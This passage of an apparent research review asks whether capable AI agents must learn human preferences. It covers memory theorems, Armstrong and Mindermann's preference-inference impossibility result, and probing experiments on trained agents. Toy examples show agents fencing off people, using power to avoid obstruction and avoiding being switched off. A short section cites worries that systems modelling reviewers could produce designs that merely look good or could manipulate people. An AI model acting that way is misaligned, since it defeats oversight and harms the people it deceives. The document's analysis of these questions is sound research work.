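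The accompanying experiment used a simulated corridor that ends in a fork. The agent had to reach the end of one arm, upper or lower, and in one of the two domains its up and down controls were swapped. An agent without memory succeeded 19% of the time, while agents with memory succeeded between 75% and 88% of the time. A memoryless agent that was told about the swap always succeeded. Choosing an arm at random would have succeeded half the time, so the 19% partly reflects a failure of training, because contradictory feedback often kept the agent from settling on an arm. Training also limited the agents with memory, since one of them reached only 78% even when told about the swap.

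A probe of the agents' activations gives clearer evidence. When agents first reached the fork, the probe identified the domain 48% of the time, no better than chance. After they had tried one arm and come back, it identified the domain 97% to 100% of the time for agents with memory and 50% of the time for the agent without. The agents with memory had learned the hidden fact from experience and kept it.

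The experiment involved no people, and the theorem requires the agent to remember very little about a person. A single bit meaning "build a fence here" would be enough, without any record of whether the person values the apples, resents the intrusion or takes things for fun. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* also proves that a model of the local dynamics can be recovered from memory, but only if the memory is good enough to evaluate extra goals that test predictions about those dynamics.

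Nayebi calculates the minimum cost of failing to make a distinction. Suppose an agent's memory is the same after two different histories, although the correct predictions are opposite. Its average regret must then be at least

q × 2m / (1 + 2m)

where q is the share of tests in which this confusion matters, and m is how far the true probabilities are from 50%. Suppose one resident has a 90% chance of objecting to an evening delivery and another has a 10% chance, so that m = 0.4. If half of all tests depend on the difference, an agent that confuses the two residents has an average regret of at least 0.22. If only 1% do, the minimum is 0.0044. An agent could then be within half a per cent of the best performance on average without knowing which resident objects.

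These results set only a minimum, and a trained network may learn more than its tasks require. Nayebi shows that two successful agents must make the same distinctions, but assumes that neither makes unnecessary ones. So the objection can defeat the claim that an agent must learn people's preferences, but the agent may still learn them.

### How preferences drop out of a task

In the simplest case, people have no influence on the task, as with the chess program and the robot in an empty corridor. Whether people influence the task depends on what the agent can do as well as on the task itself. If the corridor robot can message the person who assigns its battery time, the diagram includes a path from that person's preferences to the robot's reward.

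In other tasks, one action works well whatever people want. A robot that stops for everyone in its way doesn't need to know who would mind being pushed aside. Some zero-sum games have similar strategies, which guarantee a result against any opponent. But safe actions often depend on somebody else's knowledge. The engineer who chose the robot's stopping distance may have known a lot about what frightens pedestrians, and the robot can follow the rule without knowing any of it.

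An agent also needn't learn someone's preferences when it can see a signal, such as a price, that carries all the information relevant to its choice. Suppose a resident charges the robot 3 points to cross her drive, and going round would lose it 4. The robot should pay, whether she set the price because of the noise, her roses or a dislike of machines. If she charged 5, it should go round, whatever her reasons. But if the robot can bargain, her preferences affect its reward through her response to an offer, which it can't see in advance. For example, if she would accept 1 point, knowing this could save the robot 2.

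An agent can sometimes create a signal for itself. In the apple example, it could leave out one apple worth 1 point and see whether the person takes it. If only strict people take it, the test loses 0.5 points on average. When a fence lowers the score by 2 points, testing first raises the expected score from 8 to 8.5, compared with 9 for an agent that knew the person's type from the start. Being able to test therefore halves the value of knowing the type in advance, from 1 point to 0.5. The agent learns a fact about behaviour from the test. Tests are less useful when the person's reaction can't be undone, as with permanent shutdown.

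Power can also make preferences irrelevant. In the apple example, an agent that would otherwise build the fence against everyone gains (1 − p)c from knowing the person's type. This gain approaches zero as c, the cost of the fence, does. When c is 0.01, knowing whether the person is strict is worth 0.005 points. An agent that nobody could obstruct would gain nothing from knowing who wanted to obstruct it. Greater capability may bring greater power over people, so this is a problem for the original claim, which seemed most plausible for very capable agents.

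One weakness of the argument is that it starts with an agent that is already powerful. An agent that had to gain its power among people who might resist would first pass through a middle range of power, where knowledge of those people is most useful. It might keep that knowledge, or further training might erase it.

The other weakness is that a fence stops people from interfering but doesn't make them help. Suppose a tolerant person brings the agent fruit worth another 5 points, but only if there is no fence. If building a fence lowers the score by 0.2, an agent that doesn't know the person's type still does best to build it, and scores 9.8. An agent that knows the type scores 15 with tolerant people and 9.8 with strict ones, averaging 12.4. The value of knowing rises from 0.1 to 2.6, and would be 2.5 even if the fence didn't lower the score. Superior power therefore makes preferences irrelevant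 only if the agent can also do without people's help, or get it regardless of what they want.

### Proposals to build systems that do not model people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant called for more work on safe AI systems that do not depend on modelling humans. Their "human models" include models of what people approve of or say they want, which they distinguish from what people would want on reflection.

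One of their reasons is that a system's work is harder to check if the system models people. Suppose an AI system designs the public transport for a new city, and the design looks good to reviewers. Their approval is fairly good evidence that the design is good if the system has no model of people, but a system with a detailed model of what reviewers approve of may have produced a design that merely looks good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs, because a faulty system that understands people well is better able to manipulate them or to find the mistakes they are likely to overlook.

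The proposal depends on a system being able to do some useful tasks well while knowing little about people. Its proponents give proving theorems and atomically precise manufacturing as examples. They also expect that training in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to produce models of humans than training on text and video made by people. If they are right, what an AI system learns about people depends on its task and training data, rather than following inevitably from its capability.

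They acknowledge several difficulties. A transport system is for human passengers, so specifying the task involves information about people. Abstract puzzles can also contain information about the people who designed them. It isn't obvious how to turn success at theorem proving into a better future without a system that knows what people want. Most importantly for the claim, they write that agents operating directly in the real world "are likely to require human modelling". They give no experimental evidence for this, but the concession is notable because they are arguing for the alternative.

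### Long tasks among people who can resist or help

The main reply to the objection is that long, open-ended real-world tasks rarely stay within these conditions. People interfere, safe actions start to hinder the agent's objective, prices don't reflect everything that matters to people, and the agent needs help. *The Era of Experience*, as quoted in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, similarly suggests that a single reward might be enough to produce broadly capable intelligence, since even a simple goal can demand many skills in a complex environment.

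Suppose a delivery robot has 500 encounters with people, each worth 10 points, and can ignore what the person wants in 99% of them, for one of the reasons above. If the encounters are independent, the chance that it can do so in all 500 is about 0.7%, so the reply is right that preferences will almost certainly matter somewhere. But they would matter in only about five encounters on average. If the robot loses 2 points in each of those, it loses 10 points out of 5,000, or 0.2%, so training would put very little pressure on it to learn anything about preferences.

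The result is very different if a mistake can end the task. Suppose that in the remaining 1% of encounters, a robot that ignores preferences has a 50% chance of doing something that makes the person switch it off permanently. Its chance of completing all 500 encounters is then about 8%, and on average it completes only about 183, so it loses more than 60% of its possible score. The length of the task therefore matters much less than whether a mistake affects only one encounter or ends the whole task.

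Even then, the robot might find a precaution that works on everyone. If removing the risk took 0.2 points per encounter, the robot would lose 100 points in total, or 2% of the maximum, and it wouldn't need to know who was likely to reach for the switch. The reply is strongest where no such precaution exists or where the precaution itself provokes people. For example, a fence across a footpath may make tolerant neighbours strict, and to foresee this, an agent would need to know something about what they care about.

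How much an agent must learn about people also depends on how many different decisions it faces. To choose between building a fence and leaving the apples open, it never needs to divide people into more than two groups. If it faces 20 different yes-or-no decisions about the same person, the best combination of choices could differ across more than a million kinds of people. An agent that gets all of these decisions right has something much closer to a profile of what each person will accept. But 500 encounters on a pavement may all involve the same decision to stop or go on, and then two groups are still enough.

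An agent that learns only what its task requires would also learn more about the wishes of people who can obstruct or help it than about the wishes of people who can't. It would group a neighbour who hates the fence but is too frightened to complain with one who doesn't mind it, unless it needed the frightened neighbour's help.

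## The case that predicting people does not require representing their preferences

The frightened neighbour and the neighbour who doesn't mind behave alike, so a robot can predict both correctly without knowing that they want different things. The other main objection to the claim builds on cases like this. According to this objection, an agent among people may have to predict them very well, but it could do so by learning each person's policy, meaning how she acts in each situation, without representing what she wants.

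Suppose a woman on a diet eats the cake her colleagues leave out at work but doesn't buy cake in a shop. At least three explanations fit these facts. The points are invented.

| Account | What she wants | How she decides | Free cake at work | Cake in a shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrift | Cake (3 points) and money (the shop's cake costs 4) | Weighs everything correctly | 3, so she eats it | 3 − 4 = −1, so she leaves it |
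| Weak will | Cake (3 points), but not the weight it adds (−5) | Counts anything that comes later at half its value | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so she eats it | 1.5 − 2.5 = −1, so she leaves it |
| Habit | Nothing either way | Eats what colleagues leave out and buys what is on her list | She eats it | She leaves it |

An assistant built to give her what she wants should bring more cake if the first account is true and hide the cake if the second is true. If the third is true, it makes no difference which the assistant does. But a caterer who only needs to predict how much cake will be left over can use any of the three accounts, or none.

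More observation would help. If the shop cut the cake's price to 2 points, a thrifty woman would buy it and the other two would not. But observation has limits, even for an observer who knows everything the woman would ever do.

### A person as a planner plus a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person in two parts. A reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, stands for what the person wants. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. Her policy is then

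π = p(R)

and the observer's task is to work back from π to R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Such an observer has nothing left to predict.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner (a procedure that turns a reward function into a policy) produces that policy from that reward function. The proof chooses a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. With that planner, a woman's behaviour fits a desire for cake, a desire to be thin or a desire to go bankrupt.

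Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every number in a reward function, for example, is harmless because it leaves the best policy unchanged. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer watches a perfect planner in enough different environments, but the new ambiguity remains however many environments the observer sees. It can also be harmful. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an agent does on the person's behalf, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function.

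Three of the pairs that fit are especially simple, and they call these degenerate:

- **The indifferent planner with zero reward.** The planner always produces π, and every action has a reward of 0. The woman wants nothing and just acts as she does.
- **The greedy planner.** The reward is 1 for whatever she actually does in a situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. She wants to eat cake at work, wants to leave it in the shop, and never makes a mistake.
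- **The anti-greedy planner with the reward reversed.** The reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest. She would rather do anything else, and fails every time.

All three accounts correctly predict her behaviour in every situation. Sensible accounts can be reversed too. If the weak-willed woman dislikes gaining weight in one account, there is a reversed account in which she wants to gain it, dislikes cake, and plans as if she had the opposite preferences.

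### Why a preference for simplicity does not settle the matter

Absurd theories can fit any set of data, and scientists usually rule them out by preferring simpler theories. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns a program for any pair that fits into a program for π. So no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each degenerate pair needs only that program and a short addition. If the shortest program for π is 1,000,000 bits long and each addition takes 50 bits, every pair that fits has at least 999,950 bits, and the degenerate pairs have at most 1,000,050. The true pair can therefore be at most 100 bits shorter than the degenerate pairs.

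Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they don't claim to prove it, that the true pair is much longer because it must include the exact size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of those people would imply how far each fell short of their own goals in every such situation. In a degenerate pair the shortfall is the same everywhere, so it takes almost no space to describe. People's judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of the questions, which suggests that behaviour alone doesn't determine them.

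This part of the argument is weaker. A pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If the woman's brain combines a wish to lose weight with a tendency to discount the future, the shortest program for her behaviour may do the same, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer because they have to contain that program. Even a slight difference can matter a lot, because under the usual formal version of Occam's razor each extra bit halves a theory's probability, so 10 extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely. The same argument may also imply that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature, since someone could describe physics with a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Few people accept that conclusion.

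But the comparison with physics assumes that the simplest description of the brain separates wants from mistakes. Behaviour may come from many mechanisms, none of which is a reward function, and the shortest program for it may not contain that division. Someone would then have to decide which parts to count as wants. Even if the program does contain it, the mirror accounts, which reverse both the planner and the reward, are still a problem. They are at most a few bits longer, and differences that small depend on the programming language. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, since the indifferent planner runs as fast as the program for the policy π.

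The result shows only that an agent could, in principle, predict people perfectly without representing their true reward function. Trained agents might still represent it, because they have to guess what people will do from limited experience and with limited memory, and a theory of what people want might be the best way to do that.

### Natural abstractions

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* relies on these limits. He agrees that predictive power isn't enough, as his example of simulating people molecule by molecule was meant to show. Similarly, a simulation of every molecule in a forest contains the trees but has no part that represents "tree". Yet many neural networks trained only to predict do have such a part, often a single unit or a simple combination of a few units.

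His explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that still matters far away from it. A tree's presence predictably affects things on the other side of a field, but the position of each molecule in its trunk doesn't. Unlike a perfect simulation, a network can't track every molecule, so it has to work with summaries. Wentworth expected "human" to be a natural abstraction too, and thought values were part of that summary, roughly as branching patterns are part of the summary of a tree.

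If so, a predictor would represent values in a usable form, because doing so is the efficient way to predict people. For this reason, he put the chance of a simple, locatable representation at about 70%. He also warned that researchers might not recognise the representation if they found it, because nobody knows what kind of mathematical object human values are.

The essay had attached the 70% to human values, but Wentworth later narrowed the claim. He was confident that the inputs to human values, the things people care about such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, and he raised his estimate for that to at least 85%. He was much less sure about values themselves, which vary more between cultures than ideas of what a tree is. A network could have clear features for cake, body weight and money without having one for which of them the woman cares about most.

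### Behaviour-reading in chimpanzees

Psychologists who study animals have had a similar dispute. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) repeats a common view that great apes can predict what another individual will do, and that they must reason from its perspective to do so. In *Chimpanzee Minds: Suspiciously Human?* (2003), Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk challenged the claim that such reasoning is necessary. In experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues, low-ranking chimpanzees tended to go for food that a dominant rival couldn't see. They might have understood what the rival saw, or they might only have learned that rivals go for food they have recently faced. Povinelli and Vonk pointed out that a chimpanzee that reasons about minds has to start from behaviour anyway, so a rule about behaviour can explain the same results with one fewer step.

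Michael Tomasello and his colleagues replied that each new experiment requires another such rule, while a single understanding of seeing covers them all. A more direct reply came from a test that Povinelli and Vonk themselves had recommended. The animal learns from its own experience that it can see through one object and not through another, and then has to judge what somebody else can see through them. It cannot work out the answer from what it has observed of others' behaviour. Katja Karg and colleagues ran a version in 2015, and chimpanzees passed when they were competing with a human for food, but not when the task was to follow the human's gaze. These experiments are about what others see, and understanding what others want is a further step. But they suggest that any predictor could be tested by putting it in a situation where the regularities it has observed no longer help.

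### What a predictor loses by ignoring wants

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that anyone who predicts people without attributing beliefs and desires to them misses something real. In *True Believers* (1981) he imagined Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle in a stockbroker's body. They could predict the exact motions of his fingers as he places an order, but they wouldn't see that countless other motions would have placed the same order. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he held that a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a full list of the details. He counted beliefs and desires as real patterns, and he used the term "intentional stance" for predicting people by attributing beliefs and desires to them.

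Dennett's argument gives an agent with limited memory a good reason to represent what people want, at least if it has to predict many kinds of action. It doesn't rebut Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because Dennett accepted that two different sets of beliefs and desires might fit a person equally well, with no deeper fact making one of them correct.

Representing wants helps prediction most in new situations. In a 2017 experiment by Liu, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Spelke, ten-month-old infants watched a character jump a low wall to reach one target but refuse to jump a medium one. For a second target, it jumped the medium wall but refused a high one. When both targets were available, the infants expected it to choose the second. They had never seen it choose between the two, so a record of its past choices would not have been enough. If jumping the walls takes 1, 2 and 3 points of effort,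 the first target must be worth between 1 and 2 points and the second between 2 and 3, so the character should choose the second. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) presents a program that makes the same prediction by first inferring the preference in this way. A defender of behaviour-reading could still explain the infants' expectation with the rule that characters go to the target they have worked hardest to reach.

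Economists infer preferences for a similar reason, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and rarely changed the rate by much, so past behaviour is little help in predicting what drivers would do under a low tax. Researchers therefore estimated what drivers wanted from cars and calculated how they would respond to taxes that Denmark had never tried. Rawat and Rust also describe an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot. When the experimenters disabled two of its legs, a policy that imitated an expert failed completely, but a reward function inferred from the expert allowed the robot to learn a new way to crawl.

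Only the right reward function has this advantage, however. Rawat and Rust give a trivial one that always fits,

r̂(s, a) = log π(a | s)

which rewards each action according to how often the person already takes it. It reproduces her behaviour exactly while her environment stays the same. But it mixes what she wants with the consequences her actions used to have. If the woman avoids the shop's cake only because of its price, this function records a dislike of the shop's cake, and it goes on predicting that she will leave it when the shop gives it away.

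There is also evidence that predictors can do well without explicitly representing what people want. People often seem to follow scripts, and *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses this to predict their actions. A language model writes short programs that could have produced the actions seen so far, and statistical inference picks out the most likely ones. The method was up to 50% more accurate than the alternatives in simulated worlds, and it predicted human players about as well as other people did. This supports the objection, but not conclusively, because a program can have a goal written into it and the language model had already learned a good deal about people from their writing.

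Finally, people are good at inferring what others want. Most of the woman's colleagues would guess that she wants to lose weight and gives in to temptation, and they would probably be right. Because their theorem applies to humans as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and which mistakes they are likely to make. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hold that nobody could learn them from observation alone. Human success therefore shows that a system with the right assumptions can infer preferences, but it doesn't guarantee that an AI trained to collect apples will acquire those assumptions.

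The woman's speech is also behaviour, and all three degenerate pairs predict it, so her words alone don't settle what she wants. An agent that predicts she will say "I wish I hadn't eaten that" has to have some information about her stated wishes. But to treat her words as evidence of what she wants, the agent has to make the very reasonable but normative assumption that people usually mean what they say.

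### Answers to the impossibility result

No later work has overturned the theorem. Researchers have instead asked how much one must assume about a person's planning to infer what she wants from her behaviour.

The difficulty in inferring preferences from irrational behavior is not knowing which bias is at work. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of what the rewards near it are worth, while an over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An observer who knows about the optimism learns more about the second person's preferences than about the first's.

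The observer's model of how a person plans doesn't have to be perfect, either. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in that model can cause a large error in the inferred reward, but in its experiments the reward error consistently fell as the model became more accurate. The worst case seems to be rare, at least in the environments tested.

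A weaker assumption is that there is a limit to how badly people plan. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes several imperfect people, each with a declared limit, and keeps only the reward functions that fit all of them. In the cake example, the weak-willed woman loses 2 points by her own standards whenever she eats cake at work (3 − 5 = −2, against 0 for leaving it). A declared limit of 1 point would rule out the account that she is weak-willed, and a limit of 2 would keep it. The answer therefore depends on the limit, which can't be inferred from her behaviour. No limit rules out zero reward either, because if she wants nothing, she loses nothing whatever she does.

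Rawat and Rust report a proof that, if the observer assumes perfect planning, two sufficiently different environments are enough to determine the reward function up to a constant. They add that some predictions about new environments are the same for every reward function that fits the observed behavior, so an agent that needs only those predictions doesn't have to find the true one.

Another possible solution is to examine how a person makes decisions internally. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and be judging by the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident play that he will win. These opposite wishes lead to the same call. Someone who could read the procedure in her head might see whether it relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, provided they knew what each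 part of the procedure represented. An agent that only watches people act doesn't have that evidence.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) ran the most informative test, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They simulated 12 kinds of people, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, who moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. A neural network had to learn both how each kind planned and what it wanted. The researchers then measured how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the wants the network had inferred.

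Assuming that people plan perfectly gave 67% on average, and assuming that they plan well but with random errors gave 80%. The network reached about 90% when it learned the planner from tasks with known rewards, and 86% when it had no known rewards but started from a perfect planner and adjusted it. Modest assumptions can therefore work well. When people really did plan perfectly, though, the learned planners recovered about 87%, compared with 98% for an exact planner.

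Shah and colleagues also trained a version with no such starting point. It predicted people's moves better than any other version when the walls of the grid changed, with 62 to 73% accuracy across the 12 kinds, compared with 53 to 64% for the other networks. But acting on the wants it inferred would earn only about 3% of the possible reward. It probably needed some information about where people were trying to go in order to predict their moves around new walls. If so, it held that information in a form that only its own learned planner could use.

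## Experiments that look for human preferences inside trained agents

Shah and colleagues built their networks to infer what people want, but the original claim is about agents built for other purposes. Researchers can test it by training such an agent and then looking for preferences in its activations. Wichers did this in 2020 in a small simulated world. Most similar experiments involved no people and looked for what other programs were doing or trying to do.

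### An angry human and an electric fence

Wichers's agent earned reward by pressing a button that collected apples. Once the agent had taken too many, a simulated human became angry and started taking them back, which lowered the agent's reward. Another button switched on an electric fence, which lowered the reward at every step while it was on. If the human tried to take an apple, the fence scared the human away and then switched off. The best strategy was to switch the fence on only when the human was about to become angry.

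The agent saw this world as an image, with the human as horizontal stripes and the collected apples as vertical ones. Wichers varied the colours and positions at random. He trained the agents as deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate the total future reward, or Q-value, of each possible action. The agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value.

He then recorded activations from the last hidden layer of the best-performing agents. He labelled a moment 0 if the human was angry or the fence had scared the human away, and 1 otherwise. He trained each probe on only 50 labelled moments and tested it on 500 others.

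His measure of success was the AUC, or "area under the curve". Take one random moment when the human is content and one when the human isn't. The AUC is the probability that the probe gives the contented moment the higher score:

AUC = P( score of contented moment > score of other moment )

AUC is the share of pairs, each made of one contented and one angry moment, in which the probe scores the contented moment higher, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. Suppose a probe gives three contented moments scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two angry moments scores of 0.5 and 0.2. It puts five of the six possible pairs in the right order, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.93 means that the probe orders 93% of pairs correctly, not that it classifies 93% of moments correctly.

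| What the probe received | AUC when the agent lost reward if the human took apples | AUC when the agent lost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All activations in the layer | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| The best single activation | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| The image | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| The agent's Q-values | 0.79 | not reported |
| An autoencoder's activations | 0.60 | not reported |

The agent computes its activations from the image, so they can't contain anything about the human that its observations lacked. But training had put the information into a form that a probe could learn to read from 50 examples, and a single unit held much of it. Compressing the image did not have this effect. Wichers trained an autoencoder, a network that reduces an image to fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. A person could still count the apples in its reconstructions, but a probe of its activations reached only 0.60.

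The most important comparison is with agents that lost nothing when the human took apples. Reading the human's anger from their activations gave an AUC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.78 from the image. So playing the apple game made the anger easier to read only when it affected the agent's reward, as the value-of-information account predicts. The two versions of the game may have differed in other ways, since an agent that loses nothing has no use for the fence. But the image was about equally informative in both, which suggests that the anger was about as easy to recognise in each.

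The "preference" in this experiment was a scripted state of anger, and Wichers designed the reward so that the best strategy depended on it. The result is good evidence that an agent learns about a person when that knowledge is useful, but it can't show that every capable agent must.

The probe may also have found something other than anger. A unit that meant "time for the fence" would match the labels fairly well, because the agent should use the fence when the human is about to get angry. The Q-values, which reflect how much the agent favours the fence button at each moment, are some evidence against this, since they gave an AUC of only 0.79. Wichers did not report the more direct test of erasing the information about anger and seeing whether the agent then mistimed the fence.

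### The 2021 follow-up

Wichers and his AI Safety Camp colleagues tried more methods and a second environment in *Extraction of human preferences*. Their best method was fine-tuning, in which they took part of the trained agent's network, added new layers and trained the result on 50 labelled moments. In the apple world this reached an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.89 for a network trained only on the environment's images. Simplifying the activations first gave 0.82, and searching the agent's network for a smaller network that predicted the preference gave 0.73, both worse than the image-only network.

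The agent's advantage over the image had shrunk from 0.13 to 0.02, mainly because the image network did better than in 2020, which suggests that part of the original advantage came from a weak baseline. However, the two experiments may not have used the same task. In the 2020 paper, the agent switches on the fence to keep the human away. In the 2021 write-up, the angry human switches it on, which costs the agent reward, and the agent has to stop collecting apples in time. The team still described the environment as the one from 2020. Either they changed it or one description is wrong, so small differences between the two sets of scores mean little.

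The second environment was VizDoom, a version of the shooting game *Doom* for AI research. The agent could move left or right and fire. A monster stood in for the human, and the "preference" was whether the monster was attacking the agent or an infected marine. Fine-tuning and the image network both reached 0.82, and the smaller-network method reached 0.75. The team had also begun work on the strategy game *StarCraft II*, where training was expensive and unstable, but stopped after the VizDoom results.

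A monster's attack on a particular target is behaviour, or at most a choice, and reveals little about what the monster would want in other circumstances. An agent also may not need to know which target the monster has chosen. If the best move is to shoot the monster regardless, the first objection to the claim predicts this null result.

In the discussion below the write-up, a reader suggested that the method can only work for preferences in a middle range of difficulty, which the agent could have grasped but a network couldn't easily learn from the images alone. Some preferences, perhaps including "too many apples", are too easy because a network can learn them directly from the environment. Others, such as how sublime a haiku is, are too hard because the agent will be confused about them too. Mislav Jurić of the team agreed, saying that they had chosen their preferences mostly by intuition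 and that it would be worth studying which environments are suitable.

When an image network does as well as a probe of the agent, the agent may still represent the preference. This negative result shows only that the agent's representation doesn't make the preference easier to learn.

### Reading where other agents are going

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), published two years before Wichers's paper, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues looked inside trained agents for signs of other agents' goals. Three agents moved around a flat space with three landmarks, and they earned the most reward when each covered a different landmark without collisions. Each agent saw the positions of the landmarks and of the other two agents. The researchers recorded 4,000 episodes and trained a linear probe to predict which landmark another agent would cover at the end.

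The probe was right 50 to 70% of the time when it used an agent's first hidden layer, compared with 33% for guessing. It beat chance even at the first step and improved as the episode went on. Accuracy was lower with the raw observations or the second hidden layer, and the agent's actions gave no information. Matiisen and colleagues concluded that the first layer had made information about the others' goals more explicit.

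A simpler explanation is that the first layer had computed which landmark each agent was nearest to. A linear probe can't easily compute distances from raw coordinates, so that calculation would improve the probe's accuracy even if the agent had no notion of a goal. The experiment also defined an agent's goal as the landmark where it ended up, which makes the goal a fact about future behaviour.

Another reason for doubt is that agents trained with the standard method learned a fixed division of labour, which broke down when a partner departed from it. Each agent developed a favourite landmark. One of them took landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the three agents covered all the landmarks, so its partners could succeed without watching it. The researchers then paired each agent with two "Sheldon" agents, which always went to fixed landmarks and left one free. The agent that favoured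 landmark 3 completed the task in 78% of episodes when that landmark was free, but in only 5% when landmark 1 was free and 2% when landmark 2 was free.

Shuffling the agents' order in every episode stopped them from relying on fixed roles, and they then did about as well with unfamiliar partners as with familiar ones. The 50 to 70% figures, which are the signs of goal-reading, come from these shuffled agents, because a probe of the others could score well just by predicting each agent's favourite.

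A network can also learn to represent goals without acting. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a model that only predicts the recorded behaviour of agents working through a series of subgoals in a grid world. The recordings did not label the subgoals, but probes could recover them from the model's activations. This supports the reply that representing goals is an efficient way to predict behaviour. But the probes did worse on models trained for more than 100,000 steps, so further training can make such information harder to recover.

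### Partners in a kitchen

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) reported the best recent counterpart to Wichers's control experiment in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. They used *Overcooked-AI*, a simulated kitchen where two agents earn a shared reward for every soup they deliver. The trained agent had a memory and was paired with many partners, some quick to prepare ingredients and slow to serve, others the reverse. It received no information about a partner's speeds, but it could choose which job the partner did.

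The researchers trained linear probes to read each partner's speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they improved as the agent gained experience of its partner. They did much worse on agents that had met many partners but couldn't assign them jobs. As in Wichers's experiment, the information was easier to read when it could change what the agent should do.

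One comparison complicates this. Some agents could assign jobs but had trained with only one partner, so they had no reason to learn to tell partners apart. Yet probes predicted partners' speeds more accurately from these agents' memories than from the memories of agents that couldn't assign jobs. Perhaps any record of what happens in the kitchen reveals how fast the partner works. A probe can therefore find information about others that an agent never needed.

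The agents' behaviour suggests that they used at least some of what they remembered. Partners spent more time on the job they were faster at. When the researchers swapped a partner for one with the opposite strengths halfway through an episode, the agent reassigned the jobs and soup production recovered. In another experiment, the agents couldn't see their partners and had to judge them from the agents' own positions, the items the agents were holding and the rewards they received. Agents trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups on average, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for those without a memory. But the researchers did not erase the information about speed to see whether the job assignments got worse.

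Mon-Williams and colleagues also found that making the agent faster reduced its need to model its partner, and it settled on a policy that ignored the partner's abilities. This is a small experimental example of the argument that power makes knowledge of others less valuable. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that agents trained against varied opponents learned to identify each one during play, and argues that without such variety they have no incentive to do so.

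All this concerns what partners can do. Both players in the kitchen want soup, so the agent has no differences in preference to discover.

### Useful knowledge that ordinary training misses

The fourth step of the original argument assumes that training will find knowledge that raises the reward. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason for doubt. In one of their games, two agents collect coins of three colours. Each has its own target colour and doesn't know the other's. Their shared reward is

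R = A² + B² − C²

where A and B are the numbers of coins in the two target colours and C is the number in the third. There are four coins of each colour. Collecting all twelve would earn 16 + 16 − 16 = 16, and leaving the third colour alone would earn 32. Each agent therefore benefits from knowing which colour the other wants.

The researchers designed some agents to infer their partner's goal. Each used its own policy to work out which target colour would have led it to act as its partner had. These agents clearly outperformed ordinary agents, which had no model of the partner, so the ordinary agents had missed something useful. The goal-inferring agents also outperformed agents that learned to predict the partner's next action without estimating its goal. But the researchers had built in the assumptions that the partner plans as the agent does and wants one of three colours. Armstrong and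 Mindermann argue that nobody can learn assumptions of this kind from behaviour alone.

Small language models show a similar gap in negotiation. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with training on examples that also reason explicitly about the other party. Average utility, a measure of how well the model negotiated, was 0.454 before training, 0.500 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.546 after training on examples with explicit reasoning. Prompting the original model to reason this way didn't help.

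### Testing whether an agent uses the information

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests whether an agent uses its internal representations of its own plans. The agent solved box-pushing puzzles. Researchers used probes to find directions in its activations that corresponded to planned moves, then added those directions to the activations to make the agent represent a different plan. This changed the agent's behaviour over entire episodes. The same method could test whether an agent uses its representations of other agents' goals.

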